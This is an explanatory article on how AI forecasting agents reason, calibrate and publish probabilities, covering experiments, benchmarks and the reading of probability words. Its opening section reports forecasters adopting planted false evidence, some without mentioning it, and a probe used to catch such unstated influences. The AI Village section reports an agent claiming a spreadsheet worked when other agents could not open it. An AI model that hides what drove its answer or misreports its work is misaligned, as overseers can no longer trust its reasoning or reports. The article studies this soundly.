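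When Sarfati and colleagues added false evidence, it nearly always appeared in the forecaster's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions, and a Claude model judged whether the forecaster cited the article.

- On 81.2% of the questions, the forecaster adopted the false evidence and cited it.
- On 14.7%, it mentioned the article but resisted it.
- On 2.5%, or 12 questions, it adopted the evidence without mentioning it. That is 2.9% of the questions on which the article swayed the forecast.

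A question counted as disclosed if any of its three runs cited the article. Of the individual runs that adopted the evidence, 3.8% did not mention it.

These rates cannot be compared directly with the 23%, because a model can cite an article that is in front of it, but after a deletion there is nothing to cite, and the test can only measure whether the text looks different. Disclosure also doesn't mean that the model weighed the evidence well. The forecaster adopted the false article on more than four-fifths of the questions. A careful reader could tell from its reasoning which source to check, but the forecast would still be wrong until someone did.

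Sarfati and colleagues also describe their probe as a lie detector. Across all deletions and insertions, changes in the probe's estimate had a correlation of 0.57 with changes in the stated probability. In the 107 silent cases, the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. The probe is useful for spotting influences that the reasoning leaves out. However, the 0.22 correlation for the reasoning text covers only deletions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.57. An unexplained change in a forecast also isn't a lie, since the model may be unable to put the cause into words.

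### Answering before reasoning

For the third test, Sarfati and colleagues used a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B. They placed an empty reasoning block after the prompt, which forced the model to answer immediately. For each question, they compared ten of these runs with ten ordinary ones.

The stated confidence hardly changed with reasoning. Across questions, the rank correlation between confidence stated with and without reasoning was 0.90 on the main test set and 0.87 and 0.78 on two sets of questions from another source. The immediate answer matched the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main questions. This match is closer than it seems because runs with full reasoning also disagree with one another. In the 8B model, on average, only 66% of runs gave a question's most common answer even at the lowest temperature.

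Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, it corrected the answer after reasoning 4% of the time and ended with the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues let the model skip its reasoning on questions that already looked settled, which saved 30% to 47% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

This model's reasoning, then, mostly does not show how it reached its forecast. The prompt may have largely fixed the answer and the confidence before the model writes a passage weighing two outcomes. The confidence also stayed about the same on many questions where the answer changed, which suggests that it depends more on how hard the question looks than on how well the evidence supports a particular answer.

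It is unclear how far this carries over to other agents. These are small models trained for one task, and the prompt contains all the evidence they get. An agent investigating an outage reads new logs as it goes, so its first guess can't take into account what it finds later. A maths problem may need working out before an agent can give a good answer. Reasoning probably matters more in both cases.

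### How reasoning can raise confidence without raising accuracy

On about two-thirds of the questions, the 32B forecaster's reasoning increased the probability of the answer that was already most likely, although it added little accuracy. The model predicts its answer from text that includes the reasoning, so once the reasoning has reached a conclusion, the answer is easy to predict, whether or not the conclusion is right.

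Suppose the outage agent's reasoning settles on the settings change in 65% of runs and on the software update in the other 35%. Suppose also that once the reasoning has settled on a cause, the model names that cause with a probability of 99%. Before any reasoning, the chance that the model will end up naming the settings change is

0.65 × 0.99 + 0.35 × 0.01 = 0.647

or about 65%. After the reasoning, the token probability of the answer is 99% in every run, including the runs that blame the update. It correctly measures how well the answer fits the text and has stopped measuring how uncertain the cause is.

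Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this implicit answer conditioning and tested it on models that answer questions about images. They scored each confidence estimate by how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. These are the results for versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, a set of visual maths problems:

| | Accuracy | Ranking by token probability | Ranking by agreement among ten samples |
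|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no reasoning | 64% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary model, prompted to reason | 70% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Reasoning-trained model | 80% | 0.01 | 0.77 |

Reasoning improved the answers but made the token probabilities nearly useless for telling which answers were right. Agreement among samples became a better indicator, because each sample includes its own reasoning and the count still reflects how often that reasoning reaches a different answer. However, on a set of pet photographs, where reasoning slightly lowered accuracy, the ranking score for agreement fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

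Welch and colleagues then took 3,900 cases from another set of image questions where the reasoning mentioned the final answer, and masked each mention. The answer stayed the same, but the ranking score for its token probability rose from 0.14 to 0.48, almost the 0.50 that the model had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length cannot explain the inflated confidence.

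This is good evidence about token probabilities but not about the percentages that models write down. Welch and colleagues found no systematic inflation when they had the models judge their own answers using a version of P(True). Their results also don't show the same effect in percentages written after the reasoning, though one might expect it because those percentages are also conditioned on the reasoning.

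*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured the confidence percentages that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini stated when answering questions with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. On difficult science questions, going from low to high reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8 percentage points and lowered the calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts, accuracy rose only a little and the calibration error rose by much more. This is probably because longer reasoning can produce more text in favour of a guess without supplying a fact that the model never learned.

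The effect is easiest to see on questions that a model got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these is zero, so the calibration error equals the average stated confidence in the wrong answers, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini but only 2 for Claude. Mei and colleagues didn't test why, so answer conditioning is a plausible but unproven explanation.

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) measured uncertainty token by token in five models with at most 8 billion parameters. Uncertainty fell as the reasoning went on, whether the final answer was right or wrong, though usually by less when it was wrong. A classifier that used the level and shape of this decline predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.81, and did almost as well from the first 300 tokens. Token-level uncertainty can therefore help identify wrong answers, but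 a reader would have trouble spotting them from the text, because growing assurance there is a poor sign that the conclusion is right.

### Rereading the reasoning

Mei and colleagues also gave a model's reasoning to a fresh session of the same model and asked how confident it was in the original answer, which it could not change. They used three prompts: one was neutral, one asked the model to find flaws, and one asked it to find flaws and also left out the confidence that the first session had stated.

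The average calibration error rose slightly with the neutral prompt and fell with the two critical prompts, most of all on SimpleQA. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini improved, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its estimates between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Claude had less to gain because it had been the best calibrated of the models overall, but that doesn't explain why it got worse. Mei and colleagues suggest only that the cause may be details of Claude that are not public.

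The improvement in the other two models may also be smaller than it looks. A request to find flaws tends to lower confidence in all answers, which improves an overconfident model's calibration but not its discrimination. Mei and colleagues don't report a measure of discrimination, so they can't rule out this explanation.

The debates show a similar pattern. When Prasad and Nguyen told models debating copies of themselves to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might win, the models' bets on themselves rose by only 3.1 points over the debate instead of 11.1. But the closing bets still averaged 70, even though half of the debaters had to lose.

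An agent that rereads its own reasoning and finds it convincing again should therefore not count that as further evidence. Suppose the outage agent gave a 70% probability that the settings change caused the outage, and on rereading its argument is inclined to write 85%. The logs are the same, and the 70% already took the argument into account. The agent would have reason to revise its estimate if it found a mistake in the argument or a log entry it had overlooked.

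An agent learns more from a second look if it starts from the evidence. The agent can write down a probability before it reasons at length, then give only the logs to fresh sessions and ask each for the most likely cause and the strongest argument against it. These sessions can still share a mistake, but they won't have copied it from the first session's text. If seven out of twenty name the software update as the most likely cause, the agent should keep that possibility open, however convincing its original argument seems.

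## Publishing forecasts

Forecasting agents already use fresh sessions in this way. In a typical system, several sessions separately study the evidence on a question, such as whether a union will call a strike by the end of the year. The system then combines their probabilities and often adjusts the result before publishing it. Many such questions are settled within months, so forecasting gives unusually good evidence of how accurate agents' published probabilities are and in which direction they err.

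### From question to published number

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes each step of a forecasting system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. The system ran mainly on OpenAI's o3, which is now well behind the best models.

The system starts ten agents on the same question. Each one searches the news independently and bases its next query on what it has already found. On 64 prediction-market questions that were still open when the system made its forecasts, its Brier score was 0.100 with search. Without search, the score was 0.361, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

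Each agent then reasons about what it found and writes a draft probability. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, publishes the prompt that its test bots use for this step. Before giving a percentage, each bot writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes". Metaculus also tells the bots in the prompt that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

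The drafts differ because one agent may miss an important article while another starts from the wrong base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Averaging the drafts lowers the expected penalty. Suppose two drafts give 50% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier penalties are 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.13, while a forecast of 70%, the average of the two drafts, has a penalty of 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the drafts' penalties average 0.53 and the 70% forecast has a penalty of 0.49, so the averaged forecast does better by 0.04 either way. On 498 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark, a single draft scored 0.1182 and the average of ten scored 0.1140.

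A language model that read all ten drafts and chose a number scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. Alur and colleagues did better with a supervisor agent that looks for where the drafts disagree and runs its own searches to settle those points. The supervisor's number replaces the average only when it reports high confidence in the change. This version scored 0.1125. Finally, a statistical correction moves the combined forecast away from 50%.

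### Where AI forecasters stand in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms, and the rest are generated automatically from data such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. A test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, and p-values between 0.14 and 0.16 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These results are compatible with equal accuracy but do not prove it.

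The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for the comparison in 2024. It extrapolates from them, which it says becomes less reliable over time, and plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human baseline stays the same while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is sound.

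Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the questions from prediction platforms, the first AI system to do so. However, entrants see the current market price on these questions and can copy it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared each entry with the price it had received. As of 11 August, 442 entries had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for testing 527 forecasters at once. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median both came close. Their scores therefore don't show that either adds much information to the market price.

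Metaculus hides its human forecasts from the bots, so the bots can't copy them. Its spring 2026 tournament compared a team of ten leading bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bot team's average head-to-head score was −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal performance. In the second quarter of 2025, the score had been −20.03. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bot team won many of the others by larger margins. Individual bots were further behind, and nine of the ten professionals had a higher total score than any bot.

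AI forecasters progressed faster than Metaculus had expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems might pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and that other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

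The best systems are therefore about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary yes-or-no questions, though neither organiser has shown that they are better. They may be weaker on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

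### Correcting a pull toward 50%

Alur and colleagues found that their system was underconfident and would give 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%. They call this hedging and think it probably comes from training on human feedback.

The two printed examples of reasoning are not very convincing. In one, o3 lowered its probability that a swimming record would survive the next month from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. But the Paris Olympics were about to begin, so some caution was reasonable. In the other, it gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise over a month, when similar indices had risen in about 61% of months. The stronger evidence is that moving all the forecasts away from 50% improved the overall score.

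The correction works on log odds. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Platt scaling turns the draft p into a published p′ by the rule

logit(p′) = a × logit(p) + b

An a above 1 moves every forecast away from 50%, which forecasters call extremizing. A positive b raises all the forecasts, and a negative b lowers them. With a = 1.7 and b = 0, a draft of 70% changes as follows:

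- The odds are 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, and their logarithm is 0.847.
- Multiplying by 1.7 gives 1.440.
- The new odds are e^1.440 = 4.22, so p′ = 4.22/5.22 = 0.81.

By the same rule, 60% becomes 67%, 90% becomes 98% and 30% becomes 19%, while 50% stays where it is.

If the true chance is 90%, a forecast of 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.9 × 0.3^2 + 0.1 × 0.7^2 = 0.13. A forecast of 90% would give 0.9 × 0.1^2 + 0.1 × 0.9^2 = 0.09. The corrected forecast of 81% gives 0.098, so the correction removes about four-fifths of the 0.04 difference.

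Alur and colleagues set a to the square root of 3, about 1.73, and b to zero. They took the value of a from earlier theoretical work to avoid fitting it to their own test questions. The correction improved the score of the average of ten drafts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. They report the same score for the complete system, which includes the supervisor, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once the correction is applied. The superforecasters' median scored 0.1110 on these questions, and the difference between that and the system's score could easily be due to chance.

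The system in that comparison was also forecasting events that had already happened, using searches meant to exclude later news. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results still revealed later information, though discarding the results that a checking model flagged barely changed the score. *AI forecasting in 2026* still considers retrospective tests too weak to establish parity, and the 64 live questions were too few to show whether it had been reached.

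Training on human feedback probably doesn't fully explain the pull toward 50%, because human forecasts benefited from almost the same correction. The superforecasters' median scored best with an a of 1.72. Averaging probably contributes. Suppose half of an agent's runs find a decisive article and estimate 95%, while the other half miss it and estimate 50%. The average is 72.5%, even though no run hedged and the evidence the system found supports 95%.

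### When the correction does harm

Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% helps only if the true chance is closer to 81%, which means above about 75.5%. These are the expected Brier scores for three possible true chances:

| True chance | Stating 70% | Stating 81% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.130 | 0.098 |
| 70% | 0.210 | 0.222 |
| 40% | 0.330 | 0.408 |

The agent in the middle row was already calibrated, and the correction makes it slightly overconfident. The agent in the bottom row was on the wrong side of 50%, and the correction moves its estimate further from the truth. Alur and colleagues warn about this case, but the middle row shows that the correction can also make an estimate worse when it is on the right side of 50%.

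The right value of a also depends on the questions. When Alur and colleagues learned a and b from an older set of questions and applied them to ForecastBench, the score was 0.1104, which preserved only a little over half of the improvement. An agent that corrects its forecasts should therefore estimate a and b from its own resolved forecasts on similar questions, and recheck them whenever it changes its model or its way of combining drafts. Correcting the same forecast twice would turn 70% into 92%.

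### Research, calibration and the BTF-2 benchmark

In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) introduce Bench to the Future 2 (BTF-2), a set of 1,417 questions first asked in October 2025 and resolved by the end of that December. They saved about 10,100 web pages for each question when it was asked. Agents search these saved pages instead of the live web, so researchers can rerun a forecast without showing the agent later news. This works only for models trained before the events. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran to January 2026, appeared to have information that nobody had in October.

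Liptay and colleagues split each agent's Brier score into calibration error and refinement, their name for the discrimination term. The developers of these models have all since released newer ones.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Refinement (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
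| Grok 4.20 Beta (1,300 questions) | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Grok was the best calibrated but the least accurate, because it was poor at telling which events would happen. Perfectly correcting Opus's probabilities could improve its score by only 0.005, while Opus's advantage over GPT-5.4 in refinement was 0.016. Much of Opus's advantage came from its own research. Its score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153 when it had to use summaries that another system had gathered.

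Extremizing also wouldn't have been the obvious correction. Liptay and colleagues describe the agents' calibration curves as sagging, which would mean that events happened less often than the agents forecast. A negative b corrects that error. With a = 1 and b = −0.3, for example, 70% becomes 63% and 30% becomes 24%.

Researchers at FutureSearch, which sells forecasting, wrote the paper, and the most accurate system in it is their own. On the 1,367 questions that all the systems completed, it scored 0.119 (lower is better), compared with 0.130 for Opus and 0.125 for the average of the four agents the researchers combined. They acknowledge that their system may be overfitted to these questions. The comparison among other companies' models is more trustworthy, since FutureSearch has less reason to favour one of them.

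### Good analysis with the wrong number at the end

FutureSearch had expert forecasters examine 130 of Opus 4.6's worst forecasts on BTF-2. About half had the worst scores, and the rest trailed FutureSearch's own system by the most. The experts judged most of the 130 to be good forecasts of surprising events and found significant reasoning errors in 24. One type of error that Liptay and colleagues list is producing a great forecast and then falling back to a more conservative one, but they don't report how many of the 24 were of this type.

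*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes four cases. In the clearest, Opus estimated the probability that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It found that 1.1 million had voted in the primary and that turnout in past general elections had been 1.22 times primary turnout, which gives 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%. More than 2 million people voted.

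Opus's forecast is inconsistent with its calculation, though by less than the outcome suggests. Its estimate was only 3% above the threshold, and Opus was right that the ratio could vary. A forecast of about 55% would have fairly reflected its analysis, with a Brier penalty of 0.20 instead of 0.56.

The other cases are weaker examples. Opus gave an 8% chance of the UN Security Council adopting a ceasefire resolution and a 10% chance of confirmed talks between the United States and Venezuela. It had correctly described how each event would happen if it did, but a forecaster can do that and still reasonably think the event unlikely. In the fourth case, Opus gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, and it fell by about 5%. Opus was overconfident because it had given little thought to the election result that lifted the currency.

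The experts also looked only at forecasts that had turned out badly. If Opus often switches to a cautious number, the switch will sometimes have prevented a mistake, and those cases would not be among the 130. The audit therefore shows that the error exists, but not how common it is or whether Opus would do better on average without the habit.

Extremizing would have made the New York forecast worse, lowering it from 25% to 13%. Opus had moved toward "nothing unusual will happen", which put its forecast on the wrong side of 50%. This error differs from a pull toward 50%, and a correction based only on the final number cannot distinguish a mistaken 25% from a sound one. A second session could catch the error by reading the analysis without the number and stating what probability it supports. The instruction in Metaculus's prompt to favour the status quo may encourage this error, though it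 also guards against the opposite one.

Opus made that opposite error on a question about whether Nigerian university lecturers would begin a national strike of at least a week between 15 October and the end of 2025. The union's president had said that the next strike would be total, but also that the union would first meet to decide whether to hold it, though he spoke of deciding when to begin. Opus noted the planned meeting during its research but left this condition out of its final analysis, much as the outage agent's morning session dropped the word "probably". It gave a probability of 72%. FutureSearch's system gave 30%, citing progress in the negotiations and the approaching Christmas closure. No such strike took place.

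FutureSearch's system examined its own possible errors more often than the others did. A model ranked ten features of each written rationale by prominence, and this feature was in the top three for 37.8% of the system's rationales but only 9.5% of Opus's. However, FutureSearch designed its rationales to list the strongest arguments on each side, so the format may account for much of the difference. Schwarz (2026) says in *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* that it is unknown whether the habit improves accuracy.

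### A week of forecasts in the AI Village

In the AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, agents built on models from several companies pursue a shared goal, largely without human help. On 1 December 2025, they received a week-long assignment to forecast the abilities and effects of AI. *Forecast the abilities and effects of AI* (AI Digest, 2025) reproduces the instructions, which required the agents to state predictions as probabilities, make them objectively resolvable and include some that would resolve within a year. The agents also had to write scenarios for the years up to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans. To avoid groupthink, they were to form their own views before reading anyone else's. Six agents published forecasts in their own newsletters.

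Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the forecasters, wrote the narrative of the week, and AI Digest labels it as possibly inaccurate, so its figures are less reliable than the agents' own posts would be. According to the narrative, each agent made between 11 and 37 predictions. Sonnet 4.5 gave the lowest probability of artificial general intelligence by 2035, at 40%, and Claude Haiku gave the highest, at 55% to 60%. Some agents expected superintelligence as early as 2027 to 2029, and others after 2050. Sonnet 4.5 described this as a gap of 10 to 20 years, although the dates it reported are more than 20 years apart.

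On the second day, the agents learned that a new model, DeepSeek V3.2, had reportedly matched GPT-5 at a small fraction of the training cost. They lowered the probability of a scenario with serious technical obstacles from 40% to between 30% and 35%, and raised that of rapid acceleration from 10% to between 15% and 20%. Serious obstacles went from being four times as likely as rapid acceleration to about 1.5 to 2.3 times as likely. The agents therefore treated the news as roughly two to three times as probable under rapid acceleration as under serious obstacles. The narrative contains no argument for a ratio of that size, and cheap training could also help developers who face serious obstacles.

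Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the news "strongly validates" its 75% forecast that China would be competitive, though a single event can't strongly validate a probability. AI Digest promised to resolve the predictions individually, but its page on the week has no results, so the forecasts don't yet show how accurate the agents were.

The agents had more trouble keeping a shared record than making the forecasts. GPT-5 spent 79 minutes trying to remove one invisible character from the code for a tracking spreadsheet. GPT-5.1 later reported that the spreadsheet worked, but four other agents could not open it.

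### What to publish beside the number

A reader needs to know exactly which event the probability refers to. The Nigerian lecturers were already on strike when Opus made its forecast about them. During its research, Opus concluded that the answer was already "yes", then noticed that the strike had begun two days too early to count. Someone who saw only "72% chance of a lecturers' strike" would have made the same mistake. The published version should include the resolution criteria: the period covered, what counts as the event and which source will settle it.

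The forecast also needs a date, because news can quickly make a good estimate obsolete. In an example from Alur and colleagues, the prediction market price on whether the model Grok 4 would appear before the end of 2025 jumped to between 95% and 99% when Elon Musk announced a release date. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes forecasts from three AI companies with their reasoning, dates the Metaculus probabilities beside them to 11 August, and records a check on 19 August for questions that had since resolved. An agent that keeps a record of its beliefs can likewise publish each revision with its date and leave the old number visible.

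A written rationale lets a reader spot cases like the New York election, where the calculation conflicts with the stated probability. It should give the base rate, the main evidence on each side and what would change the forecast. It should also specify whether the number is a single draft, an average or a corrected average. Otherwise, a reader who knows that models hedge might push the forecast closer to 0% or 100% when the agent has already done so. A rationale may still omit evidence that influenced the forecast, as the experiments with deleted news articles showed.

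A reader can check whether an agent's forecasts are consistent before any outcome is known. A strike by October can't be more probable than a strike by December, and two events together can't be more probable than either one. An agent that puts the chance of a market crash at 20% if one party wins an election and 30% if it loses has to put the overall chance between 20% and 30%.

An agent whose probabilities are inconsistent could improve its score without learning anything more about the event. Suppose it gives 70% to a bill passing and, in answer to a separate question, 45% to its failing. The two add up to 115%. Lowering each by 7.5 points would reduce the sum of the two Brier penalties by 0.011 whether or not the bill passes.

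Extremizing can introduce such errors into consistent forecasts. With b = 0, the probabilities of an event and its opposite still add up to 100% after the correction. But if three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the agent corrects each one separately with a = 1.7, the results are 50%, 19% and 9%, which add up to 78%. The agent has to rescale them to about 64%, 25% and 11% before publishing, so it should run its consistency checks on the final numbers as well as on the drafts.

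## Reading other people's and agents' words as probabilities

An agent also has to read other people's and agents' estimates, many of which contain no numbers. For example, a union official might say that a strike is "likely", or another agent might report that a settings change "may well" have caused an outage. The reader has to infer what probability the writer had in mind, and intelligence analysts discovered decades ago that such inferences can be badly wrong.

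### Kent's table and how people read it

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the officials involved, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant about 65%, and that the planning staff had understood something much lower. He then asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

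Kent and a colleague first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but decided that intelligence data rarely supports such fine distinctions. Their second table started from five probabilities instead. They kept "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and ruled out modifying it with adjectives, as in "serious possibility". Many of Kent's colleagues ignored the table or laughed at it, and he gave up on making it official.

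The table below compares Kent's numbers with those from Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey of 123 people, as reported in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022). Kent treated some of the phrases as synonyms, so he gave them the same number.

| Phrase | Kent | Survey median | Survey spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% ± 6 | 95% | ± 10.9 |
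| Highly likely | 93% ± 6 | 90% | ± 8.4 |
| Likely | 75% ± 12 | 70% | ± 11.3 |
| Probable | 75% ± 12 | 70% | ± 14.7 |
| About even | 50% ± 10 | 50% | ± 4.9 |
| Probably not | 30% ± 10 | 25% | ± 14.4 |
| Unlikely | 30% ± 10 | 20% | ± 15.0 |
| Improbable | 30% ± 10 | 10% | ± 17.5 |

The medians are close to Kent's numbers in the upper half of the table and fall below them in the lower half. Kent's own essay also gives a second value for "unlikely", in a note to readers that explains it as about one chance in four. The spreads are wider for the negative phrases. "Highly unlikely", which isn't in Kent's table, had a median of 5% and a spread of 17 points. Answers can't go below zero, so some people must have given numbers far above 5%.

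"Possible" is the hardest common word to read as a probability. People put it at 37%, 42% or 46% on average, depending on the collection of judgments. These averages describe few readers, because many put it close to zero and many others put it near 50%.

According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most studies find that people interpret a phrase consistently over time but differ from one another. One person may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Readers can learn to allow for this only if they know the writer, so an agent reading a stranger's report can't.

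The event also affects how people read the phrase. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people inferred a higher probability from the same phrase when the event was common than when it was rare. If a doctor calls both a cold and a rare infection "likely", a listener may infer a higher probability for the cold. People also inferred a higher probability when the consequences were worse. They judged deafness more probable than insomnia when both were called "possible", even when the two conditions were equally common. One explanation is that speakers often soften bad news out of politeness, so a listener who hears that deafness is "possible" may reasonably suspect that the doctor thinks it more probable than the word suggests.

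### What models answer when asked about a phrase

Early language models could hardly use these phrases. Sileo and Moens gave models a description of a scene, a conclusion and two phrases for how probable the conclusion was. The phrases were at least 40 points apart on the human scale. GPT-2 preferred the right one 45.6% of the time and RoBERTa 53.2%. Guessing would give 50%, and two human researchers got 89.5%.

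Recent models do far better. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (August 2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic tested 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each prompt gave one of eleven phrases and asked how probable an event described by that phrase was, on a scale from 0 to 100 with 0, 50 and 100 defined. Each model answered ten times per phrase. On average, the models put the phrases in the same order as people do, and they nearly always gave 0 for "impossible", 50 for "even chance" and 100 for "certain".

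The largest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average, compared with 37% in the human data. Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most other phrases. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 for people and about 96 for models, so the models' figures for these two words are about 5 points higher on average. The models' averages are also more consistent, since the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100. But someone who reads a model's "unlikely" in the human way will take it to mean a lower probability than the model would, and so will be too reassured if the word describes a drug's side effects.

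The human figures come from a 1990 compilation of 20 earlier studies, so part of the gap may reflect changes in how people use the words. Petridis and colleagues also used only one prompt wording.

Asking for an explanation along with the number made most models more consistent, but it didn't bring their numbers closer to people's. It also led some smaller models to make errors. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave "impossible" a probability of 50% or even 90%. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

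### Why some studies find models less human-like

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 interpreted 11 of 17 probability phrases differently from people, and GPT-4 did so for 12. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 10 models, including GPT-4, matched typical human readings better than individual people did.

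These findings are compatible because the two teams measured different things. Tang and colleagues tested whether a model's answers could have come from the same distribution as people's answers. GPT-4 failed this test for "likely", where its median was 15 points from the human median, and passed for "almost certain" and "about even". Belem and colleagues scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number, in steps of 5. For example, if 30% of people say 70% for "likely", an answer of 70% scores 30. A model that always gives the most common answer gets the top score, which averaged 27.6 across phrases, although no group of people would answer that way. GPT-4 scored 24.4, and individual people averaged 17.6.

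Tang and colleagues also found that switching the prompt from English to Chinese moved GPT-3.5's median probability for "we doubt" by 65 points. The cause may be translation, since a common Chinese verb for "doubt" can also mean "suspect".

In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o a list of probability phrases, told it to include some in its answers to science questions, and marked the answers right or wrong. An algorithm then found the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right; GPT-4o wasn't asked what the phrases mean. The paper reports values for GPT-4o far below those for people: 0.677 against 0.92 for "almost certain", 0.355 against 0.853 for "very likely", and 0 against 0.655 for "likely".

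This measures how accurate GPT-4o was when it used a phrase. Someone who says "almost certain" and is right 68% of the time is overconfident but may still understand the phrase. The model was also told to include such phrases, so it had to hedge some answers it might otherwise have stated plainly.

The values probably aren't probabilities either. In the published comparison, the lowest phrase has a value of exactly 0, the highest has exactly 1, and every value in between is a multiple of 1/31. Percentages that covered a range of 31 points would give this pattern if they were stretched to fill the scale from 0 to 1. If so, a value of 0 for "likely" doesn't mean that answers marked "likely" were always wrong, and only the order of the phrases is informative. The order is still odd, because "very likely" ranks below "I think".

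Duan and colleagues used the human values to convert models' phrases into confidence scores. These scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on school maths problems, where the AUROC was 0.41 with the human values and about 0.6 with the fitted values.

An agent that reads "very likely" in another agent's message needs to know what probability the writer meant by the phrase and how often the writer is right when using it. The results of Petridis and colleagues help with interpreting the phrase, but only the writer's track record shows how often it is right.

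### When the reader's own opinion changes the reading

Belem and colleagues found a separate error, which occurs even when a model knows what a phrase usually means. They showed people and models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable the speaker thought the statement was. Nobody can check a claim about an unknown person's boss, so the answer depends almost entirely on the word "likely". As the reference, they used answers from 94 people to 60 such statements combined with 14 phrases.

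They then used statements that a reader would know to be true or false, such as that the capital of Peru is Lima. The task was still to judge what the speaker believed, so the truth should have made little difference. The six best-scoring models gave probabilities that were on average 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. People's readings shifted much less, and their average agreement with the reference fell by 0.9 points on these statements, compared with 4.3 for the models.

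The result also appeared in two further checks. On 400 more science statements, nine of the ten models again showed a significant gap, from 5.9 points for OLMo 7B to 17.3 for Llama 3 70B. When Belem and colleagues considered the models' full range of likely answers instead of only the top one, the gap was 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT.

A small shift can be reasonable. If Maria says only that something is "possible", the reader has to guess how confident she is, and people are more often confident of true things than of false ones. This could partly explain why the gap was largest for such a vague word. But this reasoning doesn't justify a gap of almost 50 points, and it applies equally to the human readers, who shifted far less.

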